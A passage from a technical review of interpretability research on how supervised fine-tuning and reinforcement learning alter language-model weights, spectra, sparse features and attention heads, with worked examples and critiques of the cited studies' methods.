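When two singular values are close, the first two denominators are tiny, so both angles can be large. The difference between the angles stays small as long as the update is small compared with the singular values. Any small update, even random noise, should therefore rotate the left and right singular vectors by nearly the same amount. Two separately pre-trained models don't show this pattern because the difference between their weights isn't small.

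A two-by-two case shows how sensitive the angles are:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.01 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix}1.01 & 0.01\\ 0.01 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix changes by only 1% of its size, but its left and right singular vectors both rotate by 32 degrees. A large rotation of the singular vectors therefore does not prove that what the layer does has changed much. Adding noise of the same size as the weight change to the base weights and repeating the measurement would show how much of the shared rotation is specific to training.

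He and Cao also replaced the tuned models' singular values with the base model's, multiplied by a rounded scaling factor, and performance mostly held up. The 1.5B instruct model went from 85.1% to 85.6% on GSM8K and from 65.5% to 61.7% on MATH-500, a harder mathematics test. With singular values from Qwen2.5-1.5B, it scored zero on every test. But those values were about a third smaller, so this control changed the overall scale of every matrix as well as the shape of its spectrum.

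In another test, they kept the tuned model's input directions in the attention matrices but restored the base model's output directions. Accuracy fell to zero on all four benchmarks. Applying the shared rotation to the output directions brought GSM8K accuracy back to 84.5%. They conclude that the rotation encodes what post-training taught the model. The two-by-two case suggests the weaker conclusion that each input direction needs its own output direction. The base and tuned matrices there are almost identical, yet a hybrid with only one side rotated would turn every input by about 32 degrees, which neither model does. Accuracy would therefore probably have collapsed even if post-training had taught the model nothing.

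### Splitting the update into three parts

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, avoid comparing two sets of singular vectors. They write every update in the singular directions of the base model, using the same matrix $P = U_0^\top\Delta W\,V_0$, and split it in three:

$$\Delta W_{\text{diag}} = U_0\,\mathrm{diag}(P)\,V_0^\top$$

$$\Delta W_{\text{off}} = U_0\,(P-\mathrm{diag}(P))\,V_0^\top$$

$$\Delta W_{\text{null}} = \Delta W - U_0PV_0^\top$$

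The diagonal part of the update rescales existing connections between input and output directions. The off-diagonal part, called rotation, connects old input directions to different old output directions. The null part, called routing, lies outside the base model's frame. The squared sizes of the three parts add up to the squared size of the whole update.

Take a layer with two routes whose singular vectors are just the axes:

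$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}2.2&0\\0.4&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The 0.2 is rescaling, since the first route became stronger. The 0.4 is rotation, since the first input now also affects the second output. Their squares are 0.04 and 0.16, so rescaling makes up 20% of the update by squared size. A square matrix of full rank has no null part. If the layer had a third input that $W_0$ ignored, and fine-tuning gave it a weight of 0.3, that 0.3 would be routing.

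Qi and colleagues compared successive checkpoints in 12 post-training chains built on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. SFT changed the weights by 0.6% to 29% of their size. In every transition, the average cosine similarity between the old and new lists of singular values was above 0.9999.

Cosine similarity ignores uniform scaling, so a matrix whose singular values all rose by 36% would still score 1. Apart from uniform scaling, a cosine of 0.9999 allows a typical deviation of about 1.4%, which tightly limits changes in the large singular values but allows much larger relative changes in the small ones. If the smallest singular values together made up 1% of the sum of squares, they could all shrink by 14% and the cosine would still be about 0.9999.

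Qi and colleagues seem to overstate the problem when they warn that the largest singular value dominates this measure. They report stable ranks (the sum of all squared singular values divided by the square of the largest) of 109 to 184 for the pre-trained weights, so the largest singular value contributes about 1% or less on average. The larger singular values dominate as a group.

### Removing the rescaling part

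They then rebuilt each fine-tuned model without its rescaling part and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. In 25 transitions, 10 of them SFT, the full update had improved the average score by at least one point. Without rescaling, the score stayed within 4.3 points of the full model's in 24 of the 25. Five of the SFT runs show the range:

| SFT run | Size of update | Share that is rescaling | Score before SFT | After SFT | After SFT, rescaling removed |
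|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 19% | 20.4% | 31.3 | 49.2 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base to Klear-Reasoner | 29% | 14.9% | 21.2 | 60.4 | 56.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B to Think | 25% | 0.3% | 7.3 | 61.1 | 62.0 |
| MiMo-7B | 19% | 0.5% | 9.6 | 65.6 | 66.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7% | 0.0% | 5.0 | 8.6 | 7.5 |

Only the first two rows test Qi and colleagues' conclusion well. In the other transitions, rescaling was at most 1.1% of the squared update, and they found that removing a random piece of the same size made no clear difference either. Klear-Reasoner supports their conclusion, since removing the rescaling lowered the score by 4.3 points and removing a random piece lowered it by 15.2. The distilled 1.5B model contradicts it, since removing the rescaling lowered the score by 20.3 points, compared with 5.0 for a random piece.

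Qi and colleagues treat the distilled model as an outlier caused by unusually heavy distillation. He and Cao's scaling factors for the same model suggest a more specific explanation. Its attention-output matrices had become 36% stronger, while the other six types changed by 3% to 5%. The average over all seven types is 7.8%, close to the 7.9% that Qi and colleagues report for the largest change in any singular value, relative to the top one, averaged across the model's matrices. Removing the rescaling therefore mostly returned the attention output to its old strength, and the model broke. When He and Cao replaced the model's singular values but kept a factor of 1.4 on the attention output, its GSM8K score went up. The two experiments suggest that this model depends heavily on the overall strength of its attention-output matrices and hardly at all on the detailed shape of the spectrum.

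They also disagree about why. He and Cao propose that a stronger attention output makes the model less likely to stop, which lengthens its reasoning. When Qi and colleagues removed the rescaling, the model became worse at stopping. It wrote "Wait" 172 times per answer instead of 46, and often changed direction repeatedly without giving a final answer.

A random update to a square matrix 4,096 wide would put only 0.02% of the change into rescaling, because 4,096 of the matrix's 16.8 million entries are on the diagonal. For the matrix shapes in OLMo 2 7B, a random update would put about 27% outside the frame, close to the 26.5% measured after SFT. Qi and colleagues also note that matrix shape mostly determines how the update divides between rotation and routing. Compared with a random update, the two heavily trained models contain an unusual amount of rescaling. Nearly every possible change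 lies in rotation and routing, so the finding that useful changes lie there is true but would be expected by chance.

The tests do show that SFT's gains can depend on several parts of the update working together. For Klear-Reasoner, rotation alone scored 9.5 and routing alone 9.7, both well below the base model's 21.2, but together they reached 56.1. After reinforcement learning, either part was usually enough to keep most of the final score. The benchmarks are all mathematical, so the tests don't show which part of an update causes other effects, such as instruction following or the forgetting of other skills.

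### Whether SFT and reinforcement learning write similar updates

One comparison in *GRRR* seems to suggest that the training method hardly matters. The SFT and RL models that Huan and colleagues trained on the same mathematics problems have almost identical off-diagonal updates, with a cosine of 0.98. Other pairs of models trained separately from a shared base had cosines between 0.003 and 0.146. Qi and colleagues conclude that data and compute determine where the weights move.

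A mismatch in the starting checkpoint is a likelier explanation. Huan and colleagues started from Qwen3-14B-Base, but Qi and colleagues list Qwen3-14B, which is the name of Qwen's post-trained version. If Qi and colleagues subtracted that version's weights, both "updates" would consist mostly of Qwen's post-training in reverse, and would naturally look alike. The size of the RL update fits this explanation, since it appears to be 8.3% of the weights, compared with 0.1% to 0.5% in the four other mathematics runs that applied RL directly to a base model.

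The results for RL that follows SFT don't depend on that pair. Across the chains, the RL step was between 0.4% and 17% as large as the SFT step before it and almost at right angles to it, with off-diagonal cosines below 0.008. In six of 12 transitions, the RL step pointed very slightly back against the SFT step, by more than chance would explain, but even in those six RL can have undone only about a thousandth of SFT's rotation.

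### Rotation and forgetting

That figure fits poorly with a popular explanation of forgetting. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* trained Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-7B on a card game that requires combining four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the transfer test. Transfer accuracy peaked early in SFT and then declined, even though accuracy under the training rule kept rising. An earlier paper on the same game, *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), reports that Llama's transfer accuracy was 17.5% at its peak, 9.0% at the end of SFT and 15.4% after RL.

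To find the cause, the later paper replaced parts of the final SFT model's weights with those from the checkpoint with the best transfer. Replacing the singular values changed almost nothing, but replacing the singular vectors had large effects. In Llama, restoring the vectors in the first 10 or the last 5 layers recovered transfer accuracy, while restoring them in the first 30 layers badly hurt performance on the trained task. In Qwen, restoring them hardly changed transfer accuracy. The paper concludes that forgetting and recovery follow the rotation of singular vectors.

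But when the singular values have hardly changed, restoring both sets of singular vectors is almost the same as restoring the old matrix. The experiment therefore shows that undoing the weight changes undoes their effects, but not that rotation is the harmful kind of change. Its results by layer are more informative because they suggest that Llama lost its transfer ability through particular layers, though this may not generalise. Jin and colleagues had reported that restoring the first quarter of the layers, or the directions with the top 20% of singular values, recovered 70% to 80% of transfer performance. The later paper's results for Qwen were less clear.

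*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) turned the idea into a training method. It adds a penalty to the SFT loss for each weight matrix,

$$\lambda\,\big\|U_k^\top(W-W_0)V_k\big\|_F^2$$

where $U_k$ and $V_k$ hold the base matrix's $k$ strongest singular directions, with $k=768$ and $\lambda=1$ by default. The motivation is that the gradient is concentrated there. In the first attention layer, a block with 5% of the entries held about 20% of the squared gradient, which the paper takes as a sign that the loss is especially sensitive to changes in those directions.

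The experiments fine-tuned three instruct models on mathematics and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks and six others that cover science questions, instruction following, general knowledge, safety and truthfulness.

| Model | Mathematics: before | SFT | SFT with penalty | Other tests: before | SFT | SFT with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.6 | 25.7 | 26.0 | 41.6 | 43.3 | 43.4 |
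| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.5 | 37.8 | 39.2 | 54.1 | 52.7 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 26.7 | 25.7 | 26.9 | 47.3 | 41.1 | 42.8 |

The penalty recovered about half of what Qwen-7B had lost on the other tests and a quarter of what Qwen-3B had lost. A rival method that reweights the training tokens preserved slightly more of both Qwen models' performance on those tests, but the models learned less mathematics. Part of the penalty's advantage remained after later RL, when the models trained with it scored 1.1 to 1.4 points higher on the other tests than those trained with ordinary SFT. Training with the penalty took 6% more computing time.

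The paper's plots show that the leading singular directions rotate less and that the average hidden states stay closer to the original model's. Like the drift measure of Huan and colleagues, the hidden-state plots can miss changes that leave the average the same.

The method's name is also misleading. With $k=1$, the penalty on the earlier two-by-two update acts on the 0.2, which is rescaling, and ignores the 0.4, which is rotation. With $k=768$, it restrains both rescaling and mixing among the 768 strongest routes, but those routes can still mix freely with all the others. The gains are good evidence that limiting change in the strongest routes reduces forgetting somewhat. It remains unclear whether rotation is the reason, and whether a penalty on a random block of the same size would work as well.

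### New singular directions under LoRA

All these results concern full weight updates, which have many directions. LoRA's low-rank updates can change the spectrum differently. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence* (2024), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues found that matrices tuned with LoRA contained new, high-ranking singular vectors unlike any in the base model, whereas full fine-tuning to similar performance did not create them.

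A low-rank update can introduce a new top singular direction when a more spread-out update of the same size would not. Suppose an update has a Frobenius norm of 3 and the base matrix's top singular value is 2. If the update is spread evenly over 900 directions, its singular value in each is 0.1, too small to stand out. A rank-one update has a single singular value of 3, which is larger than any in the base matrix.

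Later measurements of released checkpoints fit the contrast. If the base matrix had a stable rank of 150, a new top direction of that strength would cut it to about 68. In the 11 SFT runs that Qi and colleagues examined, the average stable rank changed by between −2.4% and +3.2%. They infer that post-training changes which directions a layer reads and writes without adding dominant ones. A new direction that ranked, say, tenth would not show up in the stable rank, so these measurements rule out only the strongest new directions.

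LoRA is therefore a poor substitute for full fine-tuning when studying what happens to old features. Freezing the original weights doesn't guarantee that these features are preserved, because a new direction that dominates the sum of the old matrix and the correction can mask weak features in the layer's output.

### What stable spectra imply about features

The weights provide little support for the compression account. If fine-tuning compressed a layer's operations wholesale, it would shrink many singular values relative to the largest, which should change both the spectral cosine and the stable rank. Both measures stay nearly constant, even in runs that changed the weights by a quarter of their size. Fine-tuning could still compress the representations, but only as in the swapped-inputs example, where the hidden states lose directions because the layer now amplifies different inputs. Measuring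 that loss requires running the model on text, because it depends on the inputs as well as the weights.

Displacement is harder to exclude. Consider an update that Qi and colleagues would count entirely as rotation:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&2\\1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both outputs now depend only on the sum of the two inputs, so the layer's output no longer contains the difference between the inputs. Qi and colleagues write that changes within the base model's frame cannot alter effective rank by construction, but here one of the two singular values drops to zero, which lowers the effective rank. Their measurements show that this does not happen to a large part of any matrix, though it could still happen to a few features.

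These measures would barely detect the loss of a single feature. If a matrix had 4,096 singular values falling evenly from 1 to 0, and any one of them were set to zero, the cosine similarity between the old and new values would stay above 0.999999. Researchers sort both lists before comparing them, so every weaker value moves up one place and the change looks like the loss of the smallest value. A fine-tuned matrix could lose dozens of features this way and still appear spectrally identical to its base.

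A feature may survive even if SFT removes one route through the weights, because another layer may still read it from the residual stream. Showing that SFT preserves representations requires evidence about particular features, such as whether the direction that encoded French text before SFT still encodes it afterwards and whether later layers still respond to that direction.

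## What happens to individual features and attention heads

Whole-layer measures can miss the loss of a weak feature, as CKA did in the four-input example. The CKA above 0.98 in most of OLMo2-32B is therefore little evidence about whether weak features survived. To look for them, researchers have split hidden states into features and checked whether particular attention heads have the same function before and after fine-tuning.

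### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A layer with 1,152 dimensions has room for only 1,152 mutually perpendicular directions, but language models appear to use many more features than they have dimensions. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that features overlap because their directions aren't perpendicular. Three features can share a plane, for example, if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

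$$u_1 = (1,\,0),\qquad u_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad u_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

When only the first feature is active, the hidden state is $u_1$, and its dot products with the three directions are $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. Setting the negative values to zero gives exactly the right answer. When the first two features are active, the same method gives $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and $0$, which are the right features at half their strength. When all three are active, they cancel and the hidden state is zero. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once.

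A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses this sparsity to recover the features. It scores each feature in a large dictionary, sets every score below that feature's threshold to zero, and adds up the directions of the features that remain. In the version that Chopra used,

$$z = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_\tau\big((h-b_{\text{dec}})W_{\text{enc}}+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = zW_{\text{dec}}+b_{\text{dec}}$$

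where $h$ is the hidden state, $z$ is the list of feature activations (nearly all of them zero), $\tau$ holds the thresholds and each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. Training adjusts the dictionary so that $\hat h$ stays close to $h$ while few entries of $z$ are non-zero. To interpret a feature, researchers look at the text that activates it most.

### Stable hidden states, unstable sparse features

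Chopra fully fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma 3 1B on each of four tasks: MultiNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), GSM8K mathematics, harmful requests from the WildJailbreak dataset, and tool calls in a fixed format. The tool-calling run used 50 examples and the others 2,000 each. Chopra then ran held-out examples through each model and a frozen sparse autoencoder, and measured the cosine between the hidden states before and after training at every token, and likewise between the sparse features.

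| Task | Measure | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Hidden states | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 |
| | Sparse features | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | Hidden states | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.968 |
| | Sparse features | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | Hidden states | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.980 |
| | Sparse features | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Tool calls | Hidden states | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.976 |
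| | Sparse features | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

These values are for the largest dictionary, with 262,144 features. The paper's introduction gives 0.509 instead of 0.557 for MultiNLI at layer 22, perhaps from a different dictionary. Chopra concludes that the hidden states appear stable even though what they represent changes significantly.

I think the contrast is less striking than it looks, because a cosine of 0.960 reflects a sizeable change. Two vectors of equal length with that cosine differ by 28% of their length, since $\sqrt{2(1-0.960)} = 0.28$. Hidden states also tend to share a large common offset. Suppose the offset makes up 90% of the squared length and fine-tuning doesn't change it. The cosine $c$ of the remaining part then satisfies $0.9 + 0.1c = 0.960$, so $c$ is 0.60. The SAE subtracts a constant vector before scoring the features, so much of the gap between 0.960 and 0.557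 could come from removing the offset. Reporting the cosine of the centred hidden states would have shown how much.

Thresholds can also magnify small shifts. In a dictionary of two features that lie on the axes, each with a threshold of 1, the hidden state $(1.02,\,0.98)$ becomes $(1.02,\,0)$, and the hidden state $(0.98,\,1.02)$ becomes $(0,\,1.02)$. The cosine similarity is 0.999 between the hidden states and 0 between their feature activations.

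Another problem is that the dictionary was fitted to the starting model. If fine-tuning rotates a feature slightly, the frozen encoder may score it lower or assign it to a neighbouring feature, even though a newly trained probe could still read it perfectly. With 262,144 directions in 1,152 dimensions, some neighbours are likely to be nearly parallel, and the sparse cosine counts a swap between two of them as a complete change. Chopra is right that a frozen dictionary can produce different features only if the hidden states have changed, but the size of the difference is a poor measure of how much the model has lost.

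The tool-calling run suggests that the sparse cosine is sensitive to small weight changes. With gradients accumulated over four steps, 50 examples allow at most 13 weight updates in one pass, yet the sparse cosine at layer 22 fell to 0.873. A dozen small updates seem unlikely to have changed much of what the model represents.

Chopra doesn't compare SFT with a random change of equal size, which would be the most useful control. One could add a random vector to each hidden state, scaled to lower the cosine to 0.960, and recompute the features. If the sparse cosine also fell to about 0.56, the drop after SFT would add no information beyond the raw cosine. If the sparse cosine stayed near 0.9, SFT would have moved the hidden states in directions that affect the features unusually strongly.

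The starting model, Gemma 3 1B IT, had already been instruction-tuned. The results therefore describe narrow fine-tuning of a chat model, and the first round of SFT on a base model may have different effects.

### Which features the update disturbs

Chopra subtracted the hidden states before fine-tuning from those after it, centred the differences and applied singular value decomposition. At layer 7, one direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance, depending on the task. At layer 22, the top direction accounted for only 17% to 33%. Chopra infers that SFT makes broad, low-dimensional shifts in early layers and more varied changes in later ones.

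The oversized state of the first token could also produce the concentration at layer 7. If one token in 50 is a beginning marker, its state has to shift only about 14 times as far as a typical token's for one direction to account for 80% of the variance. The marker's state vector is often so much longer than the others that a small relative change could produce a shift of that size. Repeating the analysis without the first token would show whether it causes the concentration.

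Chopra next shifted the original hidden states by one standard deviation along each direction and counted the features that switched on or off. For directions that switched unusually many features, a language model sorted the ten most frequently switched into seven categories. At layer 22, 40% of these features were related to programming after fine-tuning on MultiNLI and 25% after fine-tuning on GSM8K, although neither task involves code. At layer 7, half of the features for GSM8K were "collateral", meaning they concerned unrelated trivia. Chopra concludes that SFT disturbs features that have nothing to do with its task.

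These percentages are weak evidence for that claim, though it may well be true. The 40% is 4 features out of 10, and the 25% is 5 out of 20. There is also no baseline for how often code features appear in the dictionary or how easily they switch. The sorting model's instructions made "collateral" the default for any feature that seemed unrelated to an assistant's abilities, which probably describes much of a dictionary this large. The collateral share also depends heavily on dictionary size. For tool calls at layer 22, it fell from 42.5% with 16,384 features to 12% with 262,144. Centring the differences also removed any shift common to all tokens, such as a general move towards the style of the training answers, so the analysis could miss the features that changed most.

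Chopra reports that safety was the only task to disturb more features at layer 7 (30) than at layer 22 (10), and suggests that models learn safety in earlier layers. But the method takes ten features for each direction it flags, so these totals show only that it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Measured by sparse cosines, safety training instead changed layer 22 far more than layer 7, and it changed layer 7 slightly less than the other two 2,000-example runs did.

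### One dictionary for both models

A crosscoder avoids fitting the dictionary to only one of the models. It reads the hidden states of the base and chat models on the same text and computes one shared list of feature activations. From this list it reconstructs both hidden states, using a separate direction for each model:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\,\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\,\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

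Here $f_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, and the length of $d_j$ shows how much each model uses it. Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2024, compared the lengths with

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}} = \frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_j^{\,\text{chat}}\|-\|d_j^{\,\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\,\text{chat}}\|,\,\|d_j^{\,\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

A value near 1 marks a feature as chat-only, a value near 0 as base-only and a value near 0.5 as shared. Many features should be base-only if SFT displaced old features, and nearly all should be shared if it mostly preserved them.

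Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the original training loss makes features look chat-only when the base model has them too. To keep activations sparse, it adds a penalty proportional to

$$\sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j^{\,\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\,\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

This penalty causes two kinds of error:

- **Complete shrinkage.** The penalty can push a weak direction all the way to zero. As a simplified case, suppose a feature has strength $s$ in one model, and the crosscoder chooses a length $d$ to minimise $(s-d)^2+\mu d$. The best choice is $s-\mu/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\mu=1$, a feature with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model gets lengths of 0.5 and 0, so it looks chat-only.
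- **Latent decoupling.** The crosscoder can represent one shared feature as two separate ones, a base-only feature and a chat-only feature that are active together. The penalty is the same either way, so training has no reason to prefer the shared version.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues took each supposedly chat-only feature and found the multiple of it that best fits the base model's hidden states:

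$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\,\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\|^2$$

They divided this by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means the base model has it just as strongly. Fitting the base model's reconstruction and its reconstruction error separately distinguishes decoupling from shrinkage. The missing feature appears in the reconstruction after decoupling, because other features have taken its place, and in the reconstruction error after shrinkage.

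They also replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK doesn't penalise a direction's length, so it is much less likely to shrink weak directions to zero. A decoupled pair uses two of the kept activations where a shared feature uses one, so training now favours the shared feature. In the table, a feature is false if its ratio is above 0.6.

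| Models compared | Features only in the tuned model, old loss | Of these, false | Features only in the tuned model, BatchTopK | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | 0 |
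| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after further RL | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | 0 |

Chat training seems to have added few features to this layer of Gemma 2 2B. Only 134 of the dictionary's 73,728 features, about 0.2%, were specific to the chat model. A looser definition, which counts those with a ratio below 0.4 among the 3,176 features that leaned most towards the chat model, gives 979, or 1.3% of the dictionary.

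This is good evidence for preservation, but it has limits. Minder and colleagues studied only layer 13 of 26 in Gemma, and the largest changes usually come in later layers. Gemma's chat version was also trained with methods other than SFT. The crosscoder is still biased towards shared features, since a feature that improves each model's reconstruction by 0.6 is selected over one that improves a single model's by 1.0. A feature counts as "shared" if its directions in the two models have similar lengths, even if they point different ways. With BatchTopK, only 61% of shared features had a cosine above 0.9 between these directions, so chat training may have rotated many of the others.

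### What the chat-only features do

Minder and colleagues found that the chat-only features were easy to interpret. One responds to false statements by the user, another to questions about the model's own experiences, and several to different grounds for refusal. When they strengthened a feature for harmful requests and asked the model how to make cheese, it began by declining to give instructions for making cheese at home.

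About 40% of these features are active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Minder and colleagues replaced the chat model's hidden states at layer 13 with the base model's, except at template tokens. This reproduced the chat model's predictions at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top-ranked features at every token. Base models see few such markers in pre-training, so many of the new features may handle a new kind of input without taking anything away from the representation of ordinary text.

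The dictionary doesn't capture everything that chat training changed. Adding all the features' chat contributions to the base model's hidden states closed 78% of the gap in predictions near the start of a response, but only 59% over full responses. The part of the chat model's hidden states that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more than that over full responses, and it could easily include some changes to old features.

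### Features that only the base model has

Base-only features would be the most direct sign of displacement, but researchers know little about them. In Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues counted 1,437 when they trained the crosscoder with the older L1 loss and 5 when they used BatchTopK. They focused on chat-only features and don't describe what the five represent.

Some of the 1,437 features were clearly artefacts. In 109 cases, a base-only feature had almost the same direction as a chat-only one, with a cosine above 0.9. Some of these pairs were active on the same text, as expected from decoupling. About 60% were active mainly in different contexts, which suggests that fine-tuning preserved how the model encodes the concept but changed when the model uses it.

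Only five of the crosscoder's 73,728 features are base-only, which is hard to reconcile with wholesale displacement, at least in the middle of this model. But a feature counts as base-only only if its direction is less than a fifth as long in the chat model as in the base model, so one that shrank to a quarter of its original length would not count. The chat model's hidden states are also longer overall, which makes the threshold harder to meet. The crosscoder's bias towards shared features could also hide lost ones, and its dictionary may leave out rare features. A better test would apply the scaling method in reverse, to measure how much of each base-model feature remains in the chat model's hidden states.

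### Crosscoders that look harder for differences

BatchTopK found no new features in the medical version of Gemma, even though fine-tuning had presumably changed something. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that narrow fine-tuning makes changes too rare and too small to earn one of the limited places, because they hardly affect reconstruction. Their version therefore trains on the difference between the two hidden states as well:

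$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\|\,h^{\text{tuned}}-h^{\text{base}} - \sum_{j\notin S} f_j\,\big(d_j^{\,\text{tuned}}-d_j^{\,\text{base}}\big)\Big\|^2$$

Here $S$ is the one-fifth of the dictionary that the method reserves for shared features. The sum excludes $S$, so only the other features can explain the difference. The training text includes the two models' responses to the same general prompts, which makes the effects of fine-tuning easier to detect.

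Kassem and colleagues tested this on ten models fine-tuned with other researchers' methods to have a specific quirk, such as a false belief or a secret word. In each, they examined the three non-shared features with the most unequal lengths in the original and fine-tuned models. Strengthening or weakening these features changed the behaviour that fine-tuning had introduced. So fine-tuning may have made a small change with a large effect on behaviour even when an ordinary crosscoder finds nothing.

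Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used a stricter method, the dedicated-feature crosscoder, which divides the dictionary in advance into features for the first model, features for the second and shared features. Features assigned to one model cannot contribute to the other's reconstruction. On an artificial dataset with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this method recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but generally gave more false positives.

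Neither variant can show how many features fine-tuning added or removed, because researchers decide beforehand how much of the dictionary to reserve for differences. Both are better suited to finding individual features that may have been added or removed. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared models with different architectures, such as Llama and Qwen, but researchers could apply the same design to a base model and its SFT version to find features that may exist only in the base model. They could then train probes to check whether those features are really gone from the SFT version.

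### The same attention heads before and after tuning

Attention heads give more direct evidence of whether a model can still use its old features. Each layer has several attention heads, which read and write separately. If a head does the same job after fine-tuning, the features it reads must still be roughly where they were, and later layers must still respond to what it writes.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied questions that a model answers correctly until the user endorses a wrong answer. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output from a run without the user's opinion, and measured how far this restored the original answer:

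$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{opinion}}}{D_{\text{plain}}-D_{\text{opinion}}}$$

where $D$ is the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the wrong one. The effect is 0 if the replacement changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the original answer. They ran the same test on prompts that swapped the answer letters and contained no opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, heads from layer 17 upward mattered in both tests, which suggests that they retrieve whichever answer the model is about to give. A few heads in earlier layers mattered only when the user stated an opinion.

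Chen and colleagues then repeated the tests on the base model, using the letter-swap test for the late heads and the opinion test for the early ones. Because a base model has no fixed convention about who "I" is, they stated the wrong answer as a fact in the prompts for both models instead of writing "I believe the answer is".

| Heads | Slope (tuned against base) | Correlation | Shared among the ten strongest |
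|---|---|---|---|
| Late, answer retrieval | 1.01 | 0.96 | 9 |
| Early, user's opinion | 1.33 | 0.68 | 7 |

Instruction tuning clearly preserved the late heads, which kept the same function and almost the same relative strength. The early heads also existed before tuning, but tuning amplified them. The ten strongest in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. That comparison probably exaggerates the increase because the heads were chosen for their strength in the tuned model. The slope of 1.33 is a fairer estimate.

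The match may also look closer than it would on a random set of questions. The comparison used only questions that both models answered correctly without the stated answer and switched to it when it was included, so it left out questions where tuning had changed the behaviour. Because the measure divides by the total shift in scores, it would also miss a change that strengthened or weakened all the heads by the same proportion.

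Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found a similar pattern with heads whose output describes the task. For example, when a prompt asks for the capital of Japan, the output of one head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct translates into words such as "cities". They call a head a lexical task head if at least one of its ten top-ranked tokens describes the task in at least 10% of prompts of a given style. Strengthening these heads led the model to correctly answer some prompts it had previously got wrong.

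The base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B already have such heads. Yang and colleagues report that these largely overlap with the heads in the instruction-tuned versions and affect the answers to a comparable degree, although the tuned models have more of them for most of the 17 tasks. Some of the additional heads may have had the same function before tuning but fallen below the 10% threshold. For example, a head whose output named the task in 8% of prompts would be added to the count if tuning strengthened it slightly, even though its function hadn't changed.

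These results support preservation more than the chemistry circuits did, since SFT kept barely more of the original heads in those circuits than chance would predict. The method may explain part of the difference, because measuring every head's effect doesn't require searching for a sufficient set of heads. But both newer studies examine abilities the tuned models still have, such as answering factual questions and translating words. They can't show what happened to the heads behind a skill that SFT suppressed, because tracing those heads requires correct answers that the tuned model no longer gives.

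## Experiments that test whether the old representations still work

Similarity scores can't show whether later layers still respond to an old feature. In the most direct experiments, researchers either use artificial text whose features they know completely, or modify a fine-tuned model and check whether an old ability comes back.

### Deleting rules from an artificial grammar

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues pre-trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar. They then deleted half of its rules and fine-tuned the models on sequences that the remaining rules produce. Each rule spells a symbol as a pair of lower-level symbols, and every symbol has several rules, so it has several synonymous spellings. A toy version might look like this:

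| Symbol | Kept rule | Deleted rule |
|---|---|---|
| X | A B | B A |
| A | a b | c d |
| B | b a | d c |

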